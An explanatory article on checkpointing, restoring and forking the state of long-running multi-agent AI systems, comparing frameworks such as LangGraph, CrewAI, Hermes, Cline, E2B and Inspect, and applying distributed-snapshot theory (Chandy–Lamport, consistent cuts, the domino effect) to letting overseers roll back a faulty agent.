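# Checkpointing and resumable state for steering long AI agent runs

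## Long agent runs and the idea of saving their state

Checkpointing means saving a copy of a running program's state so that work can later resume from the copy instead of starting over. Engineers developed it for long computations on machines that crash. It now also matters for AI, because teams of AI agents spend hours or days on a single task, and one agent's mistake can spoil what the others build on it. With a saved copy, the overseer, meaning the person or system responsible for the run, can return the faulty agent to a point before the mistake and send it another way. Whether this can work for one agent while the others keep what they have done is much less settled than crash recovery.

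### The agent loop

A language model on its own only turns text into text. An agent is a model run in a loop by an ordinary program called the harness. The harness assembles the instructions, earlier messages and results of earlier actions into the context, which is all the text the model receives in one call. If the model's output contains a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command, edit a file or look something up, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when an output contains no tool call or the harness reaches a limit on time or money. The moment between one completed exchange and the next is called a turn boundary. Most systems save state there because no tool call is half finished.

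Suppose the task is to find out why a program's tests fail. The model first requests a test run, and the harness returns an error message. It then requests the file named in the message. By the two-hundredth call, the context holds a long history. If the model misread a figure at call 12, the misreading is still part of the text it processes on every later call. The model's weights do not change during the run, so the mistake persists in that history and in whatever the agent has since written to disk.

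The files and running programs are in a sandbox, a container or virtual machine that isolates the agent's commands from everything else. An agent's state is therefore in at least two places, the harness's history and the sandbox's contents, and a saved copy of only one may not match the other.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry state from one session to the next, describes the usual design as episodic: the agent takes a task, reasons, calls tools, gives an answer and resets. According to the survey, this makes safety much simpler, because a designer has only the single episode to check. The simplification helps less when one episode lasts for days, because most of what the next action depends on happened much earlier in the same episode.

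### Teams, and how long they now run

In a team of agents, one agent, the orchestrator, usually divides the task and gives instructions, and subagents each carry out a part. Osmani (2026), in *Claude Code Swarms*, describes this arrangement in Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, where a lead agent hands work to teammates that research, debug and build in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one can treat another like a tool, sending it a well-defined request and getting back a well-defined result, but they do worse as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. Subagents can pass on mistakes along with their results. A wrong number in a subagent's report enters the orchestrator's context like any other tool result, without being marked as wrong.

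From 7 to 17 August 2026, dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is about 13 million lines long and is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Producing it took about 6 billion output tokens (word fragments). One researcher directed the work, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the mathematical direction as occasional high-level instructions about what to prove next. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively, but they supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate. The effort succeeded after a move to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement in a graph to the smaller statements its proof depends on.

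The successful run also had mistakes, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day timeline, shows how the team dealt with some of them. On the ninth day the agents found that a statement in one branch was false as written, and in less than three hours they had corrected it and proved the whole branch. On the last day one agent reported that it had approved a false lemma in review. Another agent had computed a case that the first had only argued, and found a counterexample before anyone wrote a proof that relied on the lemma. Repairs like these take little work when a graph records which results depend on which, reviewers check a statement before others use it, and a proof checker rejects bad steps. Few other tasks have all of these safeguards; a wrong unit in a spreadsheet, for example, raises no error.

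*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second, larger and much shorter run, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. No researcher steered the team, and it used a third as many output tokens as the first run. But it had a head start, because it received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas that the first run had already proved. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. The agents shared their work through a code repository and a database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged what they had finished.

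Software supervised this second run. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a monitor reviewed the team's actions offline. Recovery here meant recovering from machine failures. When about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs exhausted its memory, disk or processors, and Anthropic's staff had to stop or restart them. Martin and the others instead gave each agent its own small virtual machine.

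Checking each command before it runs and reviewing the work afterwards don't settle what to do about a mistake discovered partway through a run. If a monitor finds at hour 20 that an agent went wrong at hour 11, the agent has already built nine hours of work on the mistake. Someone has to decide whether to repair the damage and continue, start again, or go back to hour 11.

### Saving state on machines that crash

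Returning to a saved state is an old technique. A scientific simulation may run on thousands of processors for weeks, and hardware problems are routine at that scale. *Resilience Design Patterns* (Hukerikar and Engelmann, 2017), a catalogue of ways to keep such machines useful, traces these problems to cosmic rays, manufacturing defects, ageing circuits and software bugs. It defines a fault as the underlying flaw, an error as the illegal state that results when the flaw takes effect, and a failure as what happens when the error reaches the system's outward behaviour and breaks its specification.

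If each node in a 10,000-node machine fails on average once in ten years, some node fails about every nine hours. A computation that needs all the nodes to run for twenty days without interruption therefore has practically no chance of finishing.

Checkpoint and restart gets around this. The system periodically pauses the program, copies its memory to storage that survives a crash, and lets it continue. After a crash, the program loads the latest copy and resumes from there. If the system makes a copy every hour, a crash sets the program back by at most an hour of computing plus the time to reload, however long it has been running. Business programs that processed long files of transactions used the same method, saving their place at intervals. When a program runs on many machines, the copies must also be consistent with each other, a problem studied in the theory of consistent snapshots.

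Hukerikar and Engelmann write that a resilient system must detect failures, contain them, and recover from them so that it still produces a correct result. Silent data corruption, which they also discuss, is harder to detect than a crash, and an agent's mistake is more like silent corruption than like a crash.

### Restoring, forking and replaying an agent

The vocabulary carries over to agents almost unchanged. A checkpoint is a saved copy of some or all of a run's state, from which work can continue. Restoring means loading a checkpoint, and a rollback is a restore that abandons the later work. A fork starts a second continuation from a checkpoint and keeps the first, so that an overseer can compare the two. Systems differ a good deal in what their checkpoints cover. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), an analysis of twelve checkpointing systems for agents, therefore sorts them by recovery boundary,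 which separates the state that a restore brings back from the state it leaves unchanged.

Replay and re-execution are easy to confuse because developers often call both "replay." In a replay, the harness feeds back recorded outputs. For example, it reads the model's answer at step 40 from a log instead of calling the model. In a re-execution, the harness calls the model and the tools again. For a conventional program with fixed inputs, the difference seldom matters because both give the same result. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a second call with the same context can produce a different answer. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on security problems in restoring agents, describes an agent that orders a bank transfer, returns to a checkpoint from before the order, and generates a different reference number the second time.

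Agent frameworks differ in which steps they run again after returning to a checkpoint. LangGraph represents an agent's work as a graph of steps. According to *Safe to Resume?*, a LangGraph application that goes back to an earlier checkpoint keeps everything from before that point and reruns all later steps, including model calls and tool calls. LangGraph calls this "replay", although it is re-execution. CrewAI resumes from a chosen checkpoint without repeating the tasks already marked complete in it.

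### Repeating a computation and changing it

When a machine failure interrupts a correct climate simulation, the engineer restarts it on working hardware, and it should end where the uninterrupted run would have ended. Any real difference between the two would be a sign of trouble. An overseer who restores an agent after a bad decision needs the new continuation to differ from the old one, or the restore achieves nothing. In that case, the run went wrong even though the machine worked and the harness saved everything correctly.

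The latest checkpoint is the best one to restore after a crash, but after a bad decision it very likely contains that decision. The overseer then needs an older checkpoint, and has to know roughly when things went wrong to choose it. The detection delay, the time between the fault and its discovery, determines how far back to go. Restoring the older checkpoint is not enough, because the agent then faces the same context that led to the mistake. A fresh output from the model may happen to avoid it, but a mistake caused by an ambiguous instruction or a misleading file will tend to recur unless something changes, such as a corrected instruction or an added warning.

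Some recent systems supply that difference automatically. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and environment together, then adds a "rewind memory" of information from the abandoned attempts. In scientific computing such a memory would be a defect, because it makes the second run differ from the first. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) applies a similar idea, with a checkpoint before every action. A reviewer separate from the acting agent judges whether an earlier choice caused the obstacle, and a further step picks the checkpoint to restore. Each candidate comes with a count of how often the agent has already returned to it without solving the task, and the system leaves out proven dead ends. A review can start at the agent's request or on a schedule, which is meant to catch stagnation that the agent has failed to recognise.

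Both systems let an agent out of its own difficulties. Human correction is a further use, and *ACRFence* lists it beside error recovery and the trying of alternatives among the reasons why tools such as LangGraph, Claude Code, the code editor Cursor and Google's agent development kit let their operators rewind. (The power to rewind an agent is a different thing from the power to stop one, which an overseer also needs.)

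There is still little research on rollback. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works by which operations on stored state each one covers. Retrieval appeared in 269 and writing in 200, while rollback was the rarest, appearing in 27 (about 6%). None of the 435 reports how often recovery after corruption succeeded or what resources it required.

Ding and colleagues offer these figures as a scoping estimate, not a census. Their 27 works include ones that revert a stored fact, unwind a half-finished workflow, or undo an outside effect such as a payment, which is the rarest of the three. They searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so their sample should, if anything, overstate rollback's share. The survey also covers state that outlives a session, which overlaps only partly with the state of one long run. The share of works on rollback in its sample had already grown from zero,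 though it stayed under 10%, and *AgentRewind* and *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* both appeared after the survey.

### A running example

A small invented example shows the difficulties together. An orchestrator and four subagents, A, B, C and D, start work at 0:00 (times are in hours and minutes from the start). The harness saves a checkpoint of every agent on the hour.

| Time | Event |
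|---|---|
| 0:00 | The orchestrator and subagents A, B, C and D begin work |
| 6:10 | C adopts a wrong unit conversion |
| 6:30 | C sends a table to B |
| 7:10 | The orchestrator reads a note from C |
| 7:15 | B emails figures to a partner |
| 7:30 | The orchestrator gives D a new task based on C's note |
| 8:00 | The overseer notices the mistake |

No other messages in the run matter. The detection delay is an hour and fifty minutes. The overseer wants C to redo its work with the right conversion, and wants to keep as much as possible of what the other agents have done in the meantime.

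## What a checkpoint of an agent has to contain

In the running example, the overseer wants to return subagent C to its state at 6:00, ten minutes before it adopted the wrong conversion. The harness has a checkpoint of C from that time. Whether loading it restores that state depends on what the harness copied, because an agent's state is stored in several places, each controlled by different software.

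### Conversation and plan

The first layer is the text in the context, together with the harness's record of which steps are finished and which come next. Nearly every system saves this layer because it is small and the harness already holds it. Without it, C would restart from its first instruction with no record of six hours of work, although the results would still be on disk.

When the context grows too long in a long run, the harness replaces older messages with a summary and keeps the full transcript elsewhere. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, therefore treat the context and the transcript as separate stores, and a restore has to handle both. The harness can load old messages back from the transcript, so if C's messages from after 6:10 stay there unmarked, the wrong conversion can return to the context.

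A rollback should leave some state unchanged. Shah and Kathrotia put the user's approvals and the audit log in a store that the agent cannot change. If a rollback of C also rolled back the log, the overseer would lose the evidence of what C had done wrong.

### Long-term memory

Many agents also keep notes that outlive a single conversation, such as user preferences and facts they have looked up, usually in a separate database. In LangGraph, as its developer LangChain explains, a checkpointer saves the state of one conversation thread, while a "store" outside that state holds data that several threads share. If C had written the wrong conversion into such a store at 6:20, restoring its 6:00 conversation would leave the note in place, and C could look it up and repeat the mistake.

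Restoring C's memory from 6:00 may work better than telling C to ignore anything it learned later. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on three small, older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each agent took in a long conversation, then had to answer questions as if everything after an earlier point had never happened. With the whole history in the prompt and an instruction to disregard the later part, the models had F1 scores, which here measure overlap with a reference answer, of 13.5% to 20.6%. When the system instead restored a copy of the entire memory from the earlier point, they scored 31.3% to 38.5%. With the instruction but no history in the prompt, they scored only 0.9% to 2.8%, but that may partly reflect how little information they had.

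Even the best scores are low, probably in part because the system had to work out which saved version the user meant from a request in ordinary language. On this benchmark, its first choice was right only 20.5% of the time. An overseer who picks the version by its number avoids that problem. Newer models may be better at ignoring later text, but restoring a saved memory doesn't depend on that ability.

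### Files, running programs and installed software

A coding agent deletes files, edits them and installs packages. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing such a command from the history does not undo its effect on disk. If C's conversation goes back to 6:00 but its files stay as they were at 8:00, C will find tables that it has no record of making, all computed with the wrong conversion. The opposite mismatch can do more harm, for example when the conversation records that the tests passed but the files date from before the fix that made them pass.

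Running programs are harder to save because much of what they hold is only in memory. An agent may have started a database or a web server, for example, or loaded a large dataset into a Python session. Dong and colleagues save the files and the running programs together, because restoring only the files can leave a program holding the contents of files that no longer exist, and restoring only the program can leave it working on files that have changed since it was saved. Without a copy of the memory, the harness has to rerun every earlier command, which takes longer the further the run has got.

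Some agents can do without this layer. *TenonAgent* (2026), a system that shuts sandboxes down between actions and rebuilds them later, sets out the conditions:

- The harness keeps the conversation and the plan outside the sandbox.
- Each action runs as a fresh process and needs no program left over from an earlier one.
- Everything that later actions need is in designated directories.
- All processes have ended, and the harness has recorded their results, before the sandbox shuts down.

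One background server is enough to break these conditions, and the system then leaves the sandbox running.

Installed software is on disk, but often outside the project folder, so a checkpoint of the project can miss it. If it does, a script that worked an hour earlier fails after a restore onto a new machine because a library is missing. A rollback on the same machine leaves later changes to installed software in place. If C upgraded a library at 7:00 and is rolled back to 6:00, its 6:00 code runs with the upgraded library and may give different results without any error message.

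### The model server's cache

The last layer is on the server that runs the model. For every token it processes, a model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that it reuses for all later tokens. The server can keep these in a "KV cache" so that the next call doesn't have to process the same text again. An application that holds a session open can continue from this cache and send only the new text. If the application then deletes an abandoned branch of the conversation from its own transcript, the cache may still contain that branch.

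Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested whether this leftover cache affects an agent's decisions. Their agent had to send a document to an approved recipient, and the abandoned branch had named a different one. They gave the model the same final text twice, once with the leftover cache and once with a cache rebuilt from the application's transcript. Across seven open-weight models, with nine test variants each, the leftover cache changed the decision in 25 of 63 cases, and the rebuilt cache changed it in none. In all 63 cases, the leftover cache led to the same outcome as putting the abandoned text back into the prompt.

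Two models made the wrong decision in all nine of their cases, and three, including the largest, made it in none. Because results varied so much between models, the overall rate of 25 in 63 is not an estimate of how often deployed agents go wrong. But the test does show that a correctly restored transcript doesn't prove that the rest of the agent's state was restored. The problem persisted when Zhang and Yang used LangGraph's own rollback function, which restored the transcript correctly but did not roll back the cache.

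An operator who controls the server can easily fix the problem by rebuilding the cache from the kept transcript, cutting it back to its length before the branch, or loading an earlier copy. Many servers don't have the problem, because they look up cached text by its content and reuse only what is in the current request. For a commercial service that hides its cache, Shah and Kathrotia suggest sending the whole prompt again without a server-side session, or changing the prompt's opening so that the server cannot reuse the old values. A checkpoint can therefore leave out the cache, since the server can recompute it from the text, as long as the restore discards the old one.

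### Three recovery boundaries

*Safe to Resume?* describes three kinds of recovery boundary. Some systems restore only the framework's own state, meaning the conversation, the plan and intermediate results. Others restore the workspace, mostly project files. A third group restores the operating system or virtual machine, including running programs. The study looks closely at five systems.

| System | Boundary | What it saves | When it saves | How it restores |
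|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | After each step of the graph | Loads the latest or a chosen checkpoint and reruns later steps |
| CrewAI | Framework | Task progress, outputs, agents' memory | After each completed task, by default | Loads a chosen checkpoint and skips completed tasks |
| Hermes | Workspace | Project files | Before file edits and destructive commands, once enabled | Brings back all files or one file; a full restore also undoes the last chat turn |
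| Cline | Workspace | Project files, linked to a position in the task history | After file changes and commands | Brings back the files, the history or both |
| E2B | Virtual machine | All files and memory in the sandbox | When the developer's program requests it | Starts a new sandbox from the snapshot |

A LangGraph step can run several operations in parallel. If one fails, the framework keeps the results of those that succeeded and does not rerun those operations, according to LangChain's *Checkpointers*. Developers can have it write checkpoints before the next step starts, while the next step runs, or only when the whole graph stops. The last setting is the fastest, but it leaves an overseer no intermediate point to go back to. CrewAI saves more of the agent, including its memory, knowledge sources and event history, but neither framework saves the files the agent has edited.

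Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, and Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, both copy project files into a hidden Git repository, separate from the project's own. (Git is the standard tool for tracking versions of code.) Cline does this by default and includes files that the project's own repository ignores. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* says Hermes leaves out more, including files over 10 MB, the folders where JavaScript and Python projects usually keep their libraries, and the contents of repositories nested inside the project. Hermes also takes no checkpoints of files in a container when the agent's commands run there. This is a serious gap for long unattended runs, because developers often use containers for them to limit the damage an agent can do.

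Hermes takes a snapshot of the current files before each rollback so that a user can reverse it. By default, the rollback skips any file whose contents differ from what Hermes's editing tools last wrote, to protect the user's own changes. From Nous Research's description of this rule, the rollback also seems to skip files that the agent rewrote with a shell command.

Cline lets the user restore files and conversation separately, which is convenient but makes it easy for the two to end up mismatched. According to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, Google's agent restores both with a single command and then proposes the pending tool call again, so the user can run it, change it or ignore it. An overseer who wants to redirect an agent needs a stopping point like this, just before the doubtful action.

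E2B rents out cloud sandboxes. Taking a snapshot briefly pauses the sandbox. According to E2B, the original then continues, and any number of new sandboxes can start from the copy, so each restore is in effect a fork. A lighter option saves only the disk. E2B's *filesystem only snapshots* explains that the sandbox then reboots on resuming, and the user has to restart its services.

### How often the gaps matter

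*Safe to Resume?* ran 347 tasks from two agent benchmarks on each of the five systems, for a total of 1,735 executions. It then restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per execution with the system's own restore function, and used a group of AI agents to look for five kinds of failure. In a manual check, 98.7% of the reported failures were real. Each figure below is the number of executions with at least one failure of that kind.

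| Kind of failure | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint lacked internal state that later steps needed | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 1,166 |
| Restored parts came from different moments | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 489 |
| The outside world had changed since the checkpoint | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 198 |
| Re-execution gave a different result that mattered | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 1,174 |
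| The agent lost its record of an action that had already taken effect outside | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 40 |

E2B showed none of the first two kinds because its snapshot copies all files and memory in the sandbox at one moment, so nothing inside is missing and every part dates from the same time. The snapshot doesn't cover anything outside the sandbox. If the harness runs elsewhere and keeps the conversation there, somebody has to save it at the same moment, or it won't match the sandbox.

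LangGraph and CrewAI also have zeros in the second row, but theirs are less reassuring. They save only the framework's state, so there is no second saved part that could mismatch it, and the files they omit are counted in the first row. Hermes and Cline do save files, which lowers their first-row counts somewhat and raises their second-row counts. Hermes can restore files to a much earlier point while undoing only one turn of the conversation. Cline's mismatch count probably depends on which restore option the researchers used, and a user who always restores files and history together should see fewer mismatches.

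The fourth row counts cases where the agent, restored to the same point, acted differently in a way that affected the task. An overseer who sends C back to choose another conversion wants a different result, and has the narrower worry that an approval or test result from the old path will still be treated as valid on the new one. The fifth kind was rare mainly because few of the benchmark tasks send or change anything outside the sandbox.

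The systems save at different moments, so these figures do not rank them. The study attributes CrewAI's zero in the third row to checkpoints from the start of a task, which is hard to follow because it also describes CrewAI as saving when a task is complete.

The wording of a saved conversation can also change meaning after a restore, when "now" refers to a different time. The researchers found 1,357 expressions in the agents' state that depended on outside circumstances for their meaning, most often "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178). They recommend that agents record the actual time, version or object instead.

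### What an agent does in a half-restored environment

A mismatch in state that matters makes a task fail only some of the time, and Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how often in *Crab*. They used 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that their agent had already solved in an uninterrupted run. They interrupted each run once at a random point and tried three ways of recovering. In one set of tests they replayed the model's recorded outputs, and in the other they had a live model continue from the restored state.

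| Recovery method | Solved under replay | Solved with a live model |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the chat only | 6% | 28% |
| Restore the chat and files | 48% | 34% |
| Start again from the beginning | 100% | 100% |

Restarting from the beginning solved every task, but the median task took 1.81 times as long as an uninterrupted run under replay and 1.55 times as long with the live model. In a larger evaluation with three agents, restoring the chat alone succeeded on 8% to 13% of Terminal-Bench tasks, and restoring both chat and files succeeded on 28% to 42%. The paper's own system, which also saves running programs when they have changed, recovered every task.

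Restoring only the chat solved 14 tasks with a live model and 3 under replay, probably because a live model receives the error message when something is missing and can respond to it, for example by reinstalling a package or restarting a server. Replay runs the same commands whatever the sandbox contains, so a task is likely to fail once a command needs something that is missing.

When the files were restored as well, however, the live model solved 17 tasks, compared with 24 for the recording. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent may notice something is missing and try to fix it in ways that disturb the run further. For instance, an agent might find its server down, conclude that the configuration is wrong, and rewrite a file that was fine. Chance variation in the model's answers probably explains little of the drop, since the live model solved all 50 tasks when it started again.

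Both reactions can mislead an overseer. A successful repair hides that the restore was incomplete, and may leave the agent with a different version of a library than before. A misguided repair adds a new fault to the one the overseer wanted to remove. It would make sense to tell a restored agent what was not restored, for example that the database is no longer running.

### A deliberately partial checkpoint

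Complete snapshots use a lot of resources, and a partial one is good enough for some purposes if everyone knows what it omits. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, chose this approach for Inspect, its software for running evaluations that can last for days. According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect saves the main agent's state, such as its messages; chosen directories in the sandbox, by default the home directory; and Inspect's own stored data and event history for the sample (one attempt at one test item). It does not save the memory of running programs.

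A user can ask for a checkpoint every so many turns, minutes or tokens, or leave the timing to the agent's code. The default is every 500,000 tokens. Inspect always waits for the next turn boundary, so a command that runs for ten minutes can delay a save by ten minutes. A save has four steps:

1. At each turn boundary the agent's code signals Inspect, which checks whether a checkpoint is due.
2. If so, Inspect writes out the agent's state and the event history, and backs up the chosen directories. By default it stores only what has changed since the last backup.
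3. It writes a numbered record file. The checkpoint counts as usable only once this file exists.
4. It logs the checkpoint's size and how long the save took.

The record file is written after the data, so a crash halfway through a save can't produce a checkpoint that looks complete. The next resume discards any backups that have no record.

To resume, Inspect starts a fresh container, runs the sandbox's setup script and copies in the saved directories. It then restores the agent's saved variables and reloads the event history. It also restores the sample's overall counts of tokens, cost and time, so that a crash does not reset the agent's budget. Software that the agent installed outside the saved directories is lost unless the setup script reinstalls it. Inspect never saves directories named ".cache".

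The restore writes files with full administrator rights, so Inspect checks the backup first. It rejects any backup containing device files, named pipes or programs with certain special permissions, among other things. If an agent creates one of these in a saved directory, even innocently, its sample can't be resumed. By default, a failed save only produces a warning, and the sample continues without the new backup.

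All of this is better suited to recovering from a crash than to undoing a wrong decision. Inspect resumes from the most recent usable checkpoint, which at 8:00 would already contain C's mistake. Inspect also deletes the checkpoints of a successful evaluation unless the user asks to keep them. Helpers inside an agent register their variables on the main agent's checkpoint instead of making their own, so Inspect restores them together with the main agent.

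METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, runs Inspect evaluations through its own platform, Hawk. According to METR's *Checkpointing & resume*, checkpointing is off by default and, once enabled, saves every ten minutes. It saves sandbox files only from directories named in the configuration. If the agent's code does not support checkpoints, Hawk saves none and reports no error, so METR advises users to confirm on a short run that checkpoints exist before relying on them in a run that lasts days. Hawk does not store passwords and access keys, so the user has to supply them again when resuming. The user can change some settings at that point, such as correcting the scoring function or raising the token limit, but replacing the agent's code or changing the list of saved directories breaks the restore.

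## Saved states of several agents that fit together

Suppose the overseer in the running example loads C's checkpoint from 6:00 and B's from 7:00. B's context then contains a table that C sent at 6:30, but C has no record of making or sending it. The run was never in this state, because whenever B had the table, C had a record of sending it. If B asks C about a figure in the table, C has nothing to check it against.

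### Orphan messages and lost messages

A message is an orphan if one saved state records it as received but none records it as sent. A consistent cut is a set of saved states, one per agent, with no orphan messages. C's state at 6:00 and B's state at 7:00 are therefore inconsistent. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002), the standard overview of the subject, describes a consistent state as one that could occur in a correct run without failures.

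In the opposite pairing, C's checkpoint is from 7:00 and B's is from 6:00. C's checkpoint records the table as sent, but B's doesn't record it as received. This cut is consistent because a message can be in transit. After a restore, however, nothing will deliver the table unless the harness saved a copy. Without one, the table becomes a lost message, sent but never received, and B may wait for it indefinitely.

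When messages arrive reliably and in order, counting them is enough to test a cut. For each sender and receiver, let *n* be the number of messages the sender's saved state records as sent to the receiver, and *m* the number the receiver's saved state records as received from the sender. The cut is consistent if *m* ≤ *n* for every pair, and the last *n* − *m* messages are then in transit. If only the table is counted, C's saved state from 6:00 and B's from 7:00 give *n* = 0 and *m* = 1, so that cut is inconsistent.

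The same test applies to parts of a single agent. *Safe to Resume?* treats the conversation, a tool's running program and the project folder as separate processes, each with its own history. If a note that the tests passed is restored with files from before the fix, the result is also an inconsistent cut, because the note depends on an edit that those files do not contain.

Saving every agent at the same instant would avoid orphans, but this is hard because most harnesses wait for a turn boundary before saving. Suppose agent X saves its state at 7:00 and sends agent Y a message at 7:05. Y is busy with a tool call until 7:20. If the harness then adds the message to Y's context before saving Y, the two "7:00" checkpoints contain an orphan.

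### The Chandy–Lamport algorithm

Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), showed how to record a consistent cut while every process keeps working. They illustrate the problem with two processes that pass a single token back and forth, as two agents might pass the exclusive right to edit a file. If an observer records the sender before it sends the token, then records the channel while the token is in it, the snapshot contains two tokens. If the observer records the empty channel first, then the sender after it has sent the token, the snapshot contains none.

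Their solution uses a marker, a special message that has no effect on the work itself:

1. Any process can start a snapshot. It saves its own state, then sends a marker on each of its outgoing channels before sending anything else.
2. A process that has not yet saved its state does so when its first marker arrives, before it reads anything further from that channel. It records that channel as empty and sends markers on all its own outgoing channels.
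3. After saving, each process carries on working. It also copies the messages that arrive on each remaining incoming channel until that channel's marker arrives. These copies are the messages in transit.
4. The snapshot is complete when a marker has arrived on every channel. Some process then collects the parts.

The table works through a version of Chandy and Lamport's own example, with two agents and one message in transit.

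| Step | Event | Added to the snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X saves its state and sends Y a marker | X's state |
| 2 | X sends Y a request, which travels behind the marker | Nothing |
| 3 | Y, which has not yet received the marker, sends X a report | Nothing yet |
| 4 | X receives the report | The report, as a message in transit |
| 5 | Y receives the marker, saves its state and sends X a marker | Y's state, with the report sent; the channel from X to Y, as empty |
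| 6 | Y receives the request | Nothing |
| 7 | X receives Y's marker and stops copying | Nothing more |

To restore this snapshot, the harness loads both agents and puts the report back in X's queue. The snapshot doesn't contain the request, because X's state was saved before X sent it and Y's before Y received it.

The run never passed through this exact state, because X had already sent its request when Y sent the report. But neither event depended on the other, so they could have happened in the opposite order. Chandy and Lamport prove that, in general, the system could have reached the recorded state from the state in which the snapshot began, and could have gone from there to the state in which it ended.

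Their proof labels each event "before" or "after", depending on whether it happened before or after its process saved its state. If an "after" event in one process immediately precedes a "before" event in another, the first cannot have caused the second, because any message sent after a save follows a marker, and the marker would have made the receiver save first. The two events can therefore be swapped without changing the outcome. Repeated swaps put all the "before" events first, and the snapshot is the state between the last "before" event and the first "after" event.

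An overseer can use such a snapshot to inspect a run as well as to recover it. If the snapshot shows a deadlock, in which several agents are each waiting for another and no message in transit would release them, the deadlock still exists when the snapshot is complete. A temporary condition, such as an agent being idle, may have ended by then.

The guarantee assumes that channels deliver every message in order and without errors, though delays can be of any finite length. It also assumes that the processes share no memory and that markers can reach every process from one that starts the snapshot. Elnozahy and colleagues explain that if messages can overtake one another, the sender can instead attach the marker to each later message.

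Each process must also record its own state in a single step. *Asynchronous Checkpoint for Eventually Consistent Databases* (2025) notes that a database copy could not complete any transactions while recording its state. For an agent, a single step means that nothing may change between saving the conversation and saving the files.

### Saving independently, and the domino effect

The simplest alternative is to let each process save on its own schedule, without coordination. No process waits for another during normal work, but recovery can require repeating a great deal of work. In the following invented run, X saves at 1:00, 2:00 and 3:00, and Y saves at 1:30 and 2:30. They exchange six messages, which arrive immediately, and X crashes at 3:10.

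| X or Y returns to | Message whose sending this erases | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| X to 3:00 | X to Y at 3:05 | Y must return to before 3:05 |
| Y to 2:30 | Y to X at 2:45 | X must return to before 2:45 |
| X to 2:00 | X to Y at 2:15 | Y must return to before 2:15 |
| Y to 1:30 | Y to X at 1:45 | X must return to before 1:45 |
| X to 1:00 | X to Y at 1:15 | Y must return to before 1:15 |
| Y to the start | Y to X at 0:45 | X must return to before 0:45 |
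| X to the start | None | Both agents have lost everything |

This cascade is called the domino effect. None of the five checkpoints helps, because each falls between receiving one message and sending the next. If both agents had saved at 3:00, the crash would have set them back by ten minutes.

The system needs a record of how processes depend on each other to work out how far each one must roll back. Each message includes the number of the sender's current checkpoint interval, and the receiver records it. After a crash, the system traces these dependencies from the lost work and marks every later state that relied on it. The last unmarked checkpoints of all the processes together form the recovery line, which is the most recent consistent cut.

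Storage also grows, since any older checkpoint might belong to the recovery line. According to Elnozahy and colleagues, *N* processes need to keep at most *N*(*N* + 1)/2 checkpoints in total if the system deletes those that recovery can no longer use. This limit is 15 checkpoints for a team of five agents and about 500,000 for a team of a thousand.

### Coordinated and forced checkpoints

Coordinated checkpointing prevents the cascade by having the processes save a consistent cut together. In the blocking version, a coordinator sends every process a request to save. Each process stops, waits for messages in transit to arrive, saves a tentative checkpoint and reports back. Once all have reported, the coordinator signals them to make the checkpoint permanent and continue, so every process has to wait for the slowest one.

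*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same procedure to the parts of a single agent's environment. The system waits for running commands and calls to outside services to finish, and holds back new ones. It then freezes the sandbox, saves its programs and files, and records the current position in the log of service calls. The checkpoint is valid only if every part succeeds. The system can save while the model works on its next response, when the agent would be waiting anyway.

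The Chandy–Lamport algorithm is the best-known non-blocking version, in which a process pauses only to save its own state. In another variant, a process takes part only if, since the last checkpoint, it has communicated directly or through others with the process that starts the new one. This may not exclude many agents in a team with an orchestrator, because most of them exchange messages with the orchestrator.

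After a crash, processes that coordinate their checkpoints all return to the latest common one. Each process therefore needs to store only that checkpoint, but an overseer who may discover a mistake hours later also has to keep older sets of checkpoints.

Communication-induced checkpointing lets processes save independently but sometimes forces an extra save before a process reads a message. One early rule forces this save whenever the process has sent a message since its last checkpoint. In the cascade above, Y would save at 3:05, just before reading X's message. That state fits with X's 3:00 checkpoint, so X would lose ten minutes of work and Y five. The rule would have added five forced checkpoints to the two agents' five voluntary ones.

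Another method is to number the checkpoints and attach the sender's current number to each message. If the receiver's number is lower, it saves a checkpoint under the higher number before processing the message, so that checkpoints with the same number fit together. This would fix the "7:00" checkpoints of X and Y, because X's 7:05 message would carry the new number and the harness would save Y before adding the message to Y's context.

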